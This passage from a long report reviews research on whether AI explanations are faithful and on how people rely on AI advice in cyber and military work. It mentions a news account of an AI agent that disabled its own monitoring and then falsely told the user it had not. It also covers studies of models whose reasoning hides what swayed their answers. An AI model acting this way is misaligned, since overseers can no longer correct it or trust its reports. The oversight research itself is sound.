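A finer version removes many sets of features in turn and calculates the correlation between each set's contribution, according to the explanation, and the resulting fall in the score. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. For the login alert, SHAP assigned 0.45 to the failed logins and 0.35 to the unusual address, or 0.8 to both. Removing the failed logins lowers the score by 0.6, removing the address lowers it by 0.5, and removing both lowers it by 0.8, which gives a correlation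 of 0.99. But a faulty method that swapped the two contributions would still have a correlation of 0.85, even though it would put the wrong feature at the top of the analyst's screen.

The small-change test alters the input so slightly that the model's output stays the same, then repeats the explanation. Suppose the detector also receives the session length, which changes from 300 to 301 seconds. If the top feature switches from the failed logins to the address, the analyst's next step depends on a change that did not affect the model's output. Passing this test proves little by itself, since a method that always listed the hour as the top feature would pass even though its explanations were wrong.

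Researchers can also run two methods on the same case and compare how they rank the inputs. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. In the login example, SHAP and LIME both ranked the failed logins first. If they had disagreed, at least one would have been a poor guide to what mattered most, although the two methods measure slightly different things. Agreement is reassuring only if the methods do not share a flaw.

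### The alerts from Tallinn

Most tests of this kind use public collections of artificial attacks. Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*, used real intrusion detection alerts from the security operations centre at Tallinn University of Technology, covering 60 days in early 2022. People had labelled groups of these alerts as important or irrelevant. A neural network trained on a balanced sample of the groups classified 3,985 of 4,000 test cases correctly.

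They then explained 2,000 of its outputs with LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. The last two need access to the network's internals. Integrated Gradients adds up how sensitive the output is to each feature as the input changes from a reference input to the actual one. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity on the actual input with its activity on a reference input.

| | LIME | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT |
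|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal test, correlation (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Order test (higher is better) | 60% | 64% | 74% | 78% |
| Sensitivity to small changes (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| Analysts' five features found | 53% | 47% | 34% | 68% |

The order test adds features in order of their claimed importance and checks whether their effects on the output follow the same order. DeepLIFT came first on every measure. The ranking of the other methods depends on the measure. LIME and SHAP were about equally faithful on the removal test, but LIME's explanations changed far more than SHAP's after small changes to the input. Integrated Gradients had the worst correlation but the second-best result on the order test, although both measures are meant to assess faithfulness.

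The correlations also varied widely between alerts, with a standard deviation of 0.27 for DeepLIFT and 0.38 for Integrated Gradients. A method with a good average could therefore still give an inaccurate explanation of the alert on the operator's screen.

Kalakoti and colleagues call the last row "reliability". The centre's analysts had named five features that matter in judging an alert, such as how often its detection rule fires per day, and the score is the share of these that the explanation ranked near the top. This measures agreement with experts, not faithfulness. If a model relied on an irrelevant feature, a faithful explanation would show that feature and get a low score.

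The study's main limitation for oversight is that the network made only 15 mistakes in the whole test set. At most 15 of the 2,000 explained cases were therefore errors, so the scores almost entirely measure explanations of correct outputs. An analyst most needs a faithful explanation when the output is wrong, and the study cannot show whether DeepLIFT would provide one.

### Other intrusion and malware detectors

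DeepLIFT's lead did not carry over to a larger comparison. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) tested the same four methods on four public datasets in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*. They started from the problem that altering features one by one can create impossible traffic, such as a connection whose average packet is larger than its largest. Detectors are not trained on such records, so their output on them may be arbitrary, yet the explanation depends on that output.

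The researchers therefore built versions of the methods that follow the rules of network traffic. In six of 12 comparisons, standard LIME had listed the same top features every time it ran. With the new version, the average overlap between runs in those six was 0.575, where 1 means identical lists. LIME's score on a removal test changed sign in five of the 12 comparisons. For the neural networks, its average fell from 0.28 to −0.07, meaning that features it ranked higher tended to matter slightly less. SHAP scored highest with either version, at 0.63 and 0.62. The new LIME also sampled inputs differently, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of that change from the effect of the rules, but it does show that a perfect repeatability score can result from the test's settings.

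El-Mahmoud and colleagues also measured disagreement between methods. On one neural network, the rankings from LIME and SHAP had a correlation of −0.14, so an analyst who switched methods would see an almost unrelated list of reasons for the same alert. That result comes from a single pair on one dataset, but the average across all pairs of detectors and methods was also low, between 0.26 and 0.31. Some of that wider disagreement is legitimate, because different detectors may rely on different features. The rule-based versions of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients agreed much better, at over 0.9 on three datasets. But they explained the same network and used the same kind of reference case, so their agreement is weak evidence that either was right.

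Smaller studies suggest that no method is best everywhere. *rCamInspector* (2025), a system that finds hidden cameras from their network traffic, has two classifiers. When the researchers perturbed the data, SHAP's rankings were more consistent than LIME's on one classifier (0.81 against 0.74) and less consistent on the other (0.71 against 0.86). In *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025), SHAP was less stable than a method based on formal logic and sometimes missed features critical to the attack.

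The stability of explanations also depends on the type of detector. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) applied SHAP to detectors for internet-connected devices and made small changes that left the prediction the same. XGBoost was the best detector overall, but its top features changed more often than those of a random forest. Both methods combine many decision trees. Explaining 5,000 cases took about 700 seconds for the random forest and 1.5 seconds for XGBoost, so a centre that wants the steadiest explanations might have to accept a somewhat weaker detector and much slower explanations. Tolay also notes that adversaries can manipulate explanations.

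Malware detectors that represent a program as a graph of code blocks need a different removal test. An explanation for such a detector highlights part of the graph. If the explanation is faithful, the detector should give the same verdict when it receives only the highlighted part, but not when it receives only the rest. Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues (2025) warn in *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* that a high score on the original program may not hold after small changes to the program, so they also measure consistency.

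Scores conflict partly because faithfulness is loosely defined. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that measures differ because "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation claims about the model or which comparisons would test that claim. For the login alert, "the alert needed the unusual address" and "the address contributed 0.35" can both be true, but they require different tests. A military buyer told that an explanation is faithful should therefore ask which test it passed and on what kind of cases.

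### Rationales written by language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) describe three ways this text can look like a record of how the model reached its answer without being one, and each needs its own test.

- The model may settle on an answer and then compose reasons for it. Researchers look for this by planting a hint and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.
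- Writing may help the model compute even though the words do not describe the computation. Researchers alter or cut the text and see whether performance suffers as expected.
- The exact wording may carry information that a reader cannot see. Researchers paraphrase the text and check whether the model then does worse.

The hint experiment is the best known. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it in four steps.

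1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. The researcher keeps only the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option, since the hint probably caused the change.
4. A second model reads the reasoning and judges whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

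The faithfulness rate is the share of cases kept in step 3 that pass step 4. A targeting assistant could fail in the same way if its instructions mention that the commander already suspects a certain building. It might recommend the building for that reason but cite vehicle movements in its rationale.

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that cues in a prompt could sway a model's answer even when its reasoning never mentioned them. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut short and corrupted the reasoning of Claude models, and found that the answer depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had used 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The models tested in all three studies are now old.

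Young tested 12 models with openly available weights and found that they acknowledged hints at rates from 40 to 90 per cent, with an average of 70. The kind of hint mattered more than model size, which made little difference. Models acknowledged a hint from a supposed leaked answer key in 79 per cent of cases, but a reminder that they had chosen the same option before in only 36 per cent. The low figure is a concern for systems in which one agent reviews an earlier agent's nomination, because the earlier result may influence the review without appearing in the rationale.

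The most important result for operators is that the models often mentioned the hint in their working text but left it out of their final answers. A rough keyword count found a mention in about 87 per cent of working texts but only 29 per cent of final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its working texts and in none of its final answers. An interface that shows only the final answer could therefore omit the information that would make an officer doubt it.

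These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 75 per cent, nearly double the earlier figure, perhaps because the hints were more explicit. Judging the same responses differently raised the average across all models from 70 to 83 per cent. The experiments are good evidence that unacknowledged influence is common, but not a reliable estimate of how often it would occur in a military system.

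Planted hints are also artificial. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work that found unfaithful reasoning without them. In one example, a model answered yes when asked whether X is greater than Y, answered yes again when asked whether Y is greater than X, and justified both answers.

#### The newest models

Evidence on the leading models of late 2026 comes mostly from their developers. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less faithful in some scenarios than an earlier model's. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its audits, though less in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind does not systematically report faithfulness in its safety reports. None of the three publishes tests covering all the failures listed above, and their methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

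GPT-6 Astra can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. On easier questions, a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. As models improve, they may need written reasoning for fewer military tasks, and the text beside a recommendation may reveal less about what caused it.

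A related problem is that AI agents can give false accounts of their actions. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that removed a monitoring tool and then told the user it had not.

#### Evidence in favour of rationales

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, take a more favourable view. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, make decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted the decision for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

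(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, the explanations have removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, for a score of 30 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent. A model's own explanations improved predictions more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that they contain some information about how the model decides.

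But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. An officer who read the first rationale would have learned a rule that the model did not follow. Even at the lowest rate, a targeting officer who reads 200 rationales a week could meet about ten like this, and nothing in the text would distinguish them from the others.

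### What an operator can check

An operator can check whether source data is accurate without knowing how the AI reached its output. The records may be old, incomplete or forged, but intelligence staff already have ways of dealing with those problems.

Operators cannot inspect the model, so they cannot check whether an attribution or rationale describes it accurately. Someone must therefore show beforehand that the explanation is faithful for that model and that kind of input, including cases where the model is wrong. The result may not hold after a model update.

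Even without proof that a rationale is true to the model, an analyst can use it to find facts worth checking. But finding 200 failed logins in the log does not show that the model relied on them, or that nothing else influenced the recommendation.

Even perfectly faithful explanations would leave many errors hidden. Suppose an AI is wrong on ten of 100 alerts. In four of them, it relied on something irrelevant, such as a quirk of its training data, and a faithful explanation gives the analyst a reason for doubt. In the other six, it used sensible evidence but lacked a fact, such as the maintenance schedule. A faithful explanation then presents sensible grounds for a wrong conclusion, and may make the analyst more confident in it. If the analyst notices the problem in half of the first four, the explanations help catch two of the ten errors. Computational tests cannot measure how often analysts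 notice the problem, because that depends on what people do with the explanation.

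## What experiments with civilians show about explanations and reliance

Most controlled experiments on AI advice use civilians, such as students, online workers and sometimes doctors. Their results are a reasonable starting point for predicting how military operators will respond, but studies of analysts and soldiers may correct those predictions.

### Averages across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference.

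Relative skill mattered much more. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite a team that ran the same design on several tasks. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they were right 90 per cent of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they were right only 69 per cent of the time. People who are good at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI.

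For *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same researchers used AI agents to find and code newer experiments on generative AI, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers by October 2026. As before, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains, but that finding is exploratory and applies only to gains over people alone.

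To measure what explanations add, researchers have to compare AI advice that includes them with AI advice alone. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, made this comparison across studies with 7,706 participants and found an effect size (*g*) of 0.09 in favour of explanations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical participant with explanations would outscore about 54 per cent of those given AI advice alone. The effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias, and 0.28 in studies with a high risk. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly in their effects.

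These averages measure overall performance, so they do not show whether people catch more of the AI's errors.

### Explanations that make all advice more persuasive

In many early experiments the AI was far more accurate than the participants, so the participants could improve just by agreeing with it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by choosing cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Its 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a written argument for the logic questions.

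People working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone in every condition, but explanations did not significantly improve results over showing the AI's confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the net change was minimal. The highlights added little reading because they were part of the review, but some of them confused participants in a pilot study, who asked for better ones.

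### When checking takes less effort than solving

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposed that people often accept wrong advice because checking it is too much work, and tested this in five experiments with 731 participants. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted a route, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

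In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route did not change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest maze, a 50-by-50 grid, it reduced over-reliance, because following one route is much easier than searching the whole maze. A route written out as "left, up, right" took more effort to check and helped less. People in this experiment also put a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation easier to read, which is when explanations helped more.

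Fok and Weld (2023) generalized this in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets the user check the answer with less effort than solving the task alone. Of the 29 results they tabulate, only five involved explanations that allowed such checking, and in all five the person and AI together beat either alone. Three others showed the same advantage, but people did as well when shown only the AI's answer and confidence. This pattern supports their account, but they classified the explanations after the results were known, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

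A simple calculation makes the account more precise. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong, *s* the effort of solving the task alone, *c* the effort of checking the AI's answer, and *L* the harm from acting on a wrong answer, all in the same unit. Assume that a check reveals every error and that the user then solves the task correctly. The expected costs are:

- accepting without checking: *pL*
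- solving alone: *s*
- checking, and solving only if the answer is wrong: *c* + *ps*

Checking is the best strategy when *c* is less than both (1 − *p*)*s* and *p*(*L* − *s*). Suppose solving takes ten minutes and an error does as much harm as losing 100 minutes. A check is then worthwhile if it takes less than nine minutes when the AI is wrong one time in ten, or less than 54 seconds when it is wrong one time in 100.

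The account makes different predictions for three military tasks.

Suppose software marks one lorry in an image of a thousand vehicles as a rocket launcher. A box around the lorry should help, because an analyst can inspect one vehicle in seconds but would need much longer to search the whole image. If a tarpaulin covers the lorry, the analyst also needs an earlier image. An analyst also can't use a highlight to verify that an image contains no launchers. Fok and Weld describe a similar limit in mazes, where showing that one route is illegal does not prove that there is no legal one.

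For the network alert about the 3 a.m. login, an entry in the maintenance schedule should help the analyst more than SHAP scores, because it takes a minute to read and might be enough to resolve the alert. If there is no entry, the analyst still has to investigate.

In a proportionality judgement, staff can check how many people were in a building and when a drone last saw them, but they cannot check in the same way whether the expected harm is "excessive", because that question has no demonstrably correct answer. The account therefore predicts that explanations can help staff verify the facts behind the judgement, but not the verdict. A fluent argument for the verdict could still make a commander more likely to agree with it.

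Fok and Weld also consider an explanation's faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision, because even an unfaithful explanation can point to the right log entry. Their argument is convincing only if the user can check that entry.

### Explanations and sources from language models

Language models can supply a rationale and links to sources for almost any answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of both. They gave 308 American adults hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An AI answered, sometimes wrongly, with a rationale, three clickable sources, both or neither.

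| | Answer only | Rationale | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| Minutes per question, wrong answers | 0.89 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.44 |
| Rating of the justification out of 7, wrong answers | 2.8 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 5.4 |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed more with wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Rationales increased agreement with both. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, though people spent about half a minute longer on each wrong answer. Adding a rationale to the sources removed most of the sources' benefit in catching errors, yet people rated the justification much higher.

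The best design depends on whether the designer wants people to be right more often overall or to catch more of the AI's errors. If these rates held for an AI that was right 90 per cent of the time, people would be correct in 74 per cent of cases with both and 69 per cent with sources alone. But they would catch only 23 per cent of the AI's errors with both, compared with 32 per cent with sources alone.

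Some rationales contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered yes to the question about Brazil and then gave population figures that implied the answer was no. People relied less on wrong answers when the rationale contradicted itself. An operator can check a rationale for contradictions without knowing the subject, but only three of the 12 rationales for wrong answers had any.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares ways of checking an AI's answer against a document. People worked faster with either retrieved passages or a language model's explanation than with the document alone. But with explanations, they relied more on the AI's answers and were worse at spotting wrong ones. Passages were a good compromise for simple checks, while the full document may be better for complex ones. This would favour showing a targeting officer the relevant lines of an intelligence report,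 with a link to the whole report.

#### People often leave sources unopened

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people clicked on a source in only 22 to 28 per cent of the cases that included sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), users hovered over or clicked on references less than 25 per cent of the time with each of several chatbots, although their satisfaction was high. People interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) valued sources but admitted they might not check them when they were in a hurry.

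Citations can make an AI's answers seem more trustworthy even when users feel no need to check the sources. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) found this in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, a study of 20 people using Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. An officer who sees five intelligence reports listed under a target nomination may react the same way. Displaying the decisive passage would at least let the officer read it without opening the report.

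#### Where a model's argument helped

Language-model explanations can help people catch errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten LSAT logic questions each, chosen so that GPT-5, which assisted them, was right on six and wrong on four. When GPT-5 was wrong, people who saw only its answer rejected it and found the right one 27.5 per cent of the time. With GPT-5's explanation, people did so 47.5 per cent of the time. They also agreed with right answers in 89 per cent of cases instead of 63, and gave the explanations the highest ratings for clarity.

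The verification account plausibly explains this result, because a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check each step of the argument. But each group had only 20 people, and even those with explanations failed to correct more than half of the errors.

The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which 100 people each looked for the missing panel in a pattern. People who saw a language model's explanation corrected 16 per cent of its errors, and those who saw the AI's probability for each option corrected 37.5 per cent. The difference between the conditions was just short of statistical significance. A verbal description of shapes may be harder to check than the shapes themselves, which is a reason to be cautious about written rationales for image-based targeting.

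*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) also reports that people corrected more answers than they spoiled after reading a model's analysis, for every model tested. This is good evidence that the analyses were useful overall. It does not show that people could recognise the bad ones, because analyses that are usually accurate produce a net gain even if readers believe all of them.

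#### Learning from feedback

People might learn to recognise bad advice if they find out afterwards what the right answer was. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss five reasoning questions with a language model instructed to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the helpful model 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the helpful model persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 per cent.

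In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review. When people had explanations but no feedback, people working with the AI did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30) but too uncertain to rule out no effect. None of the original studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may have contributed to the contrast.

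Military users may not get feedback on whether the AI was right. A planner may never learn whether a server belonged to the unit the AI named, and a strike can destroy the evidence that would have shown a mistake. Exercises with known answers could provide that feedback if the AI makes similar errors in the exercise and in the field.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Psychologists call this and similar interventions, such as a forced wait, cognitive forcing. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that in a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cognitive forcing made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but also less likely to accept right advice. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

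Forcing designs do not always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. They worked particularly badly for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

People who decide before seeing an AI's answer can still gain false confidence from a later explanation. In a smaller experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people answered visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37 to 50 per cent after they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence did not rise until they saw the explanation, which left accuracy almost unchanged at 49 per cent.

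The method also takes time, since the user has to work through every case. If judging an alert without the AI takes two minutes and checking the AI's answer takes 30 seconds, 200 alerts would take 400 minutes instead of 100. A centre could reserve the method for alerts that might lead to drastic action, such as disconnecting a server.

A stricter version never shows the person the AI's advice. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a person and an AI judge each case independently, and a tiebreaker decides when they disagree. In a comparison based on more than 50,000 human choices, this was more accurate than giving people AI advice with explanations, except when people did no better than chance. The method needs extra work only when the person and the AI disagree, but it cannot catch an error they both make.

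### What may not carry over to soldiers

Training could make soldiers better than these volunteers at catching errors. An imagery analyst who knows what a launcher looks like can check whether a highlighted lorry is one, while an untrained volunteer may have to guess. In *AutoAnalysis*, online workers benefited less from AI than other participants did. But training helps only if the interface shows information that the operator is trained to judge. Expertise in imagery, for example, will not help an operator detect that an informer lied.

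High stakes could encourage more checking. In the maze experiments, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money. Military decisions matter far more, but they often come with time pressure, which can discourage checking. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on pathology, participants' final estimates lay on average about halfway between their own judgement and the AI's advice. Time pressure appeared to increase the weight they gave the advice, and they moved towards it whether it was better or worse than their own estimate.

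Volunteers in these experiments could reject the AI's answer without having to justify the decision to a superior who wanted a target approved. An officer under that pressure may accept a doubtful recommendation despite having noticed the problem. Measures of what volunteers notice could therefore overstate how many errors officers would stop.

The volunteers also saw far more errors than operators of a good system would. The AI was wrong on 20 per cent of the mazes and 40 per cent of Cohen and colleagues' logic questions. If a fielded system is wrong once in 100 cases, an operator can spend days checking correct recommendations, and each check seems less worthwhile. In the earlier calculation, a tenfold drop in the error rate reduced the time worth spending on a check tenfold. Checking would still be justified because a wrong strike does so much harm, but a tired operator may not feel that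 it is after 99 correct nominations.

Finally, an enemy can tamper with the evidence. The sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment were real and mostly accurate, so people who opened them could often see that the AI was wrong. An enemy who plants false radio traffic could mislead both the AI and the officer who reads the intercepts to check it. The officer would then need evidence from a separate channel, such as a drone image of the site.

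## Studies with cyber analysts at work

Professional analysts might resist wrong advice better than the volunteers in most experiments do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared experiments and found that automation bias was common among online workers who judged matters they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing a task from their own job showed much less or none. However, this pattern is based on only seven studies of such experts, and the result of a larger trial with security analysts was less reassuring.

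### A randomised trial with planted errors

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails reported by employees as suspicious. Bono randomly assigned 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft to three groups. Each analyst had to classify 25 real emails as malicious or harmless, and could earn more by being fast and accurate.

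- The 52 analysts in the control group received the emails in random order, without any AI.
- Another 56 saw the AI's verdict on each email and could open a short rationale. They also knew roughly how often the AI was right. The emails it had labelled malicious came first.
- The other 59 received the emails in the same order as the second group but did not know that an AI had set it.

The AI had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted two errors in each queue: a harmless email labelled malicious and a malicious one labelled harmless. For the malicious email, Bono used the rationale from a similar harmless one. For example, a message impersonating Microsoft 365 was paired with the rationale for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. The rationale seemed sensible because no detail in it obviously conflicted with the email.

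| Share of analysts' answers that matched the AI's label | Control group | With verdict and rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious email, labelled malicious | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless email, labelled malicious | 48% | 54% |
| Harmless email, labelled harmless | 65% | 86% |
| Malicious email, labelled harmless | 17% | 46% |

The control group never saw the AI's labels, so its column shows how often analysts would have reached the same answer without them. Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. Analysts in the control group caught 83 per cent of the attacks that the AI had labelled harmless, while those who saw the labels caught 54 per cent.

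The verdicts also prevented many false alarms. In a queue with 19 correct "harmless" labels and one wrong one, they reduced the expected number of false alarms by about four but raised the expected number of missed attacks by 0.29. On these figures, showing the verdicts does more harm than good if a missed attack is more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm, which is probably the case for a phishing email that gives an intruder an administrator's password.

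Bono concludes instead that, because analysts tend to agree with "harmless" verdicts, the product should close those emails without human review, as it already does. With those emails closed automatically, analysts with the AI found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group, and Bono attributes 83 per cent of the gain to the shorter queue. But when analysts reviewed attacks that the AI had wrongly judged harmless, they still caught more than half of them, and they would catch none if the software closed those emails first.

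When Bono assumed that the AI finds 80 per cent of attacks, analysts using the shorter queue found 70 per cent on average, compared with 79 per cent for the control group. Adjusting for experience reduced the estimated loss to four percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Bono treats this as a sign that the shorter queue saved time without reducing protection, but the result is also compatible with a real loss.

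The trial can't separate the effect of the rationale from that of the verdict. The verdict was on the main screen, but the rationale was in a separate text file that some analysts may never have read. The queue order could also have affected the results, because analysts with the AI always saw the mislabelled attack after the emails labelled malicious. Microsoft was testing its own product, though this finding is unfavourable to it. Still, the trial is good evidence that professional experience does not prevent automation bias, even on a familiar kind of task.

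### Comparing styles of explanation

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation. Rajhans, a manager at the security company Palo Alto Networks, recruited 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each participant classified four simulated alerts with each of four versions of a dashboard. One version, the hybrid, showed a confidence bar and let users open a rationale underneath.

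| | Confidence | Rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Reported workload, out of 100 | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Changed first judgement | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between the hybrid and counterfactual explanations. Counterfactuals took the most effort to use, partly because users could move sliders to see when the AI's output would change. One participant called them the clearest way to test whether the AI's logic matched their own. Rationales were the fastest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

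Rajhans did not include a condition with the AI's recommendation alone, so these results cannot show whether any of the explanations improved on it. The paper also doesn't report how often the recommendations were wrong, so the hybrid's higher accuracy may only reflect more agreement with the AI. The number of changed judgements doesn't settle this, because it includes changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right.

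The paper's "trust calibration" score has a similar problem. It comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation, so its rise from 54 with confidence displays to 78 with the hybrid shows that people trusted the AI more, but not that they trusted it at the right times. The accuracy gap is also small in absolute terms, at 2.6 correct answers on four alerts (65 per cent) compared with 3.3 (82 per cent). Rajhans describes the resulting design advice as preliminary, which seems right.

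### SHAP and LIME in a tool for analysts

*More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a study at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, with US defence funding, that added SHAP and LIME to a tool for cyber analysts who test software. A neural network estimated whether each Python file implemented machine learning, which could help analysts decide what needed further testing. The tool then highlighted the words that, according to SHAP or LIME, had counted for or against the output.

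Users welcomed having some explanation, and it increased their confidence in using AI. The explanations also helped them question the model. One user asked whether it should rely on words like "def" and "print", which appear in many kinds of Python programs. In another example, the model gave a file named "uses_np_no_ml.py" an 87.4 per cent chance of containing machine learning. Judging by the name, the file used the NumPy mathematics library but contained no machine learning. Suh and colleagues mention NumPy as one of the cues the model had learned, so highlighting it could help an analyst who knows the library to spot this kind of error.

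Suh and colleagues used both SHAP and LIME, hoping that two methods would make the explanations more robust. But SHAP sometimes marked a word as strong support for the output while LIME marked the same word as strong evidence against it, which confused users. Computational tests have also measured such disagreements. Analysts found it a burden to go through the highlighted words in each file, and they wanted a summary that would interrupt their work less.

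Analysts and developers had trouble telling the model from its explanations. Even after the team clarified the difference, analysts tended to expect SHAP and LIME to retrain the model and correct its mistakes without human help. This misunderstanding could weaken oversight, because analysts who notice that the model relies on "print" may not report it if they expect the software to fix it.

Suh and colleagues had not carried out a formal evaluation. They based their observations on repeated demonstrations to stakeholders and people similar to the intended users, and did not report how many people took part. The paper is useful for identifying problems designers should expect, but it can't show how common those problems are or whether the highlights helped anyone catch more errors.

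### Whether analysts can vouch for an AI's reasons

A security operations centre (SOC) might ask its analysts to approve an AI's rationale as well as its verdict, which assumes that analysts who reach the right verdict also know the reasons for it. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested that assumption without any AI in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* They gave 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe six cases from that SOC. The analysts had 30 minutes and their normal access to logs and records, and were told to explain each decision as specifically as possible.

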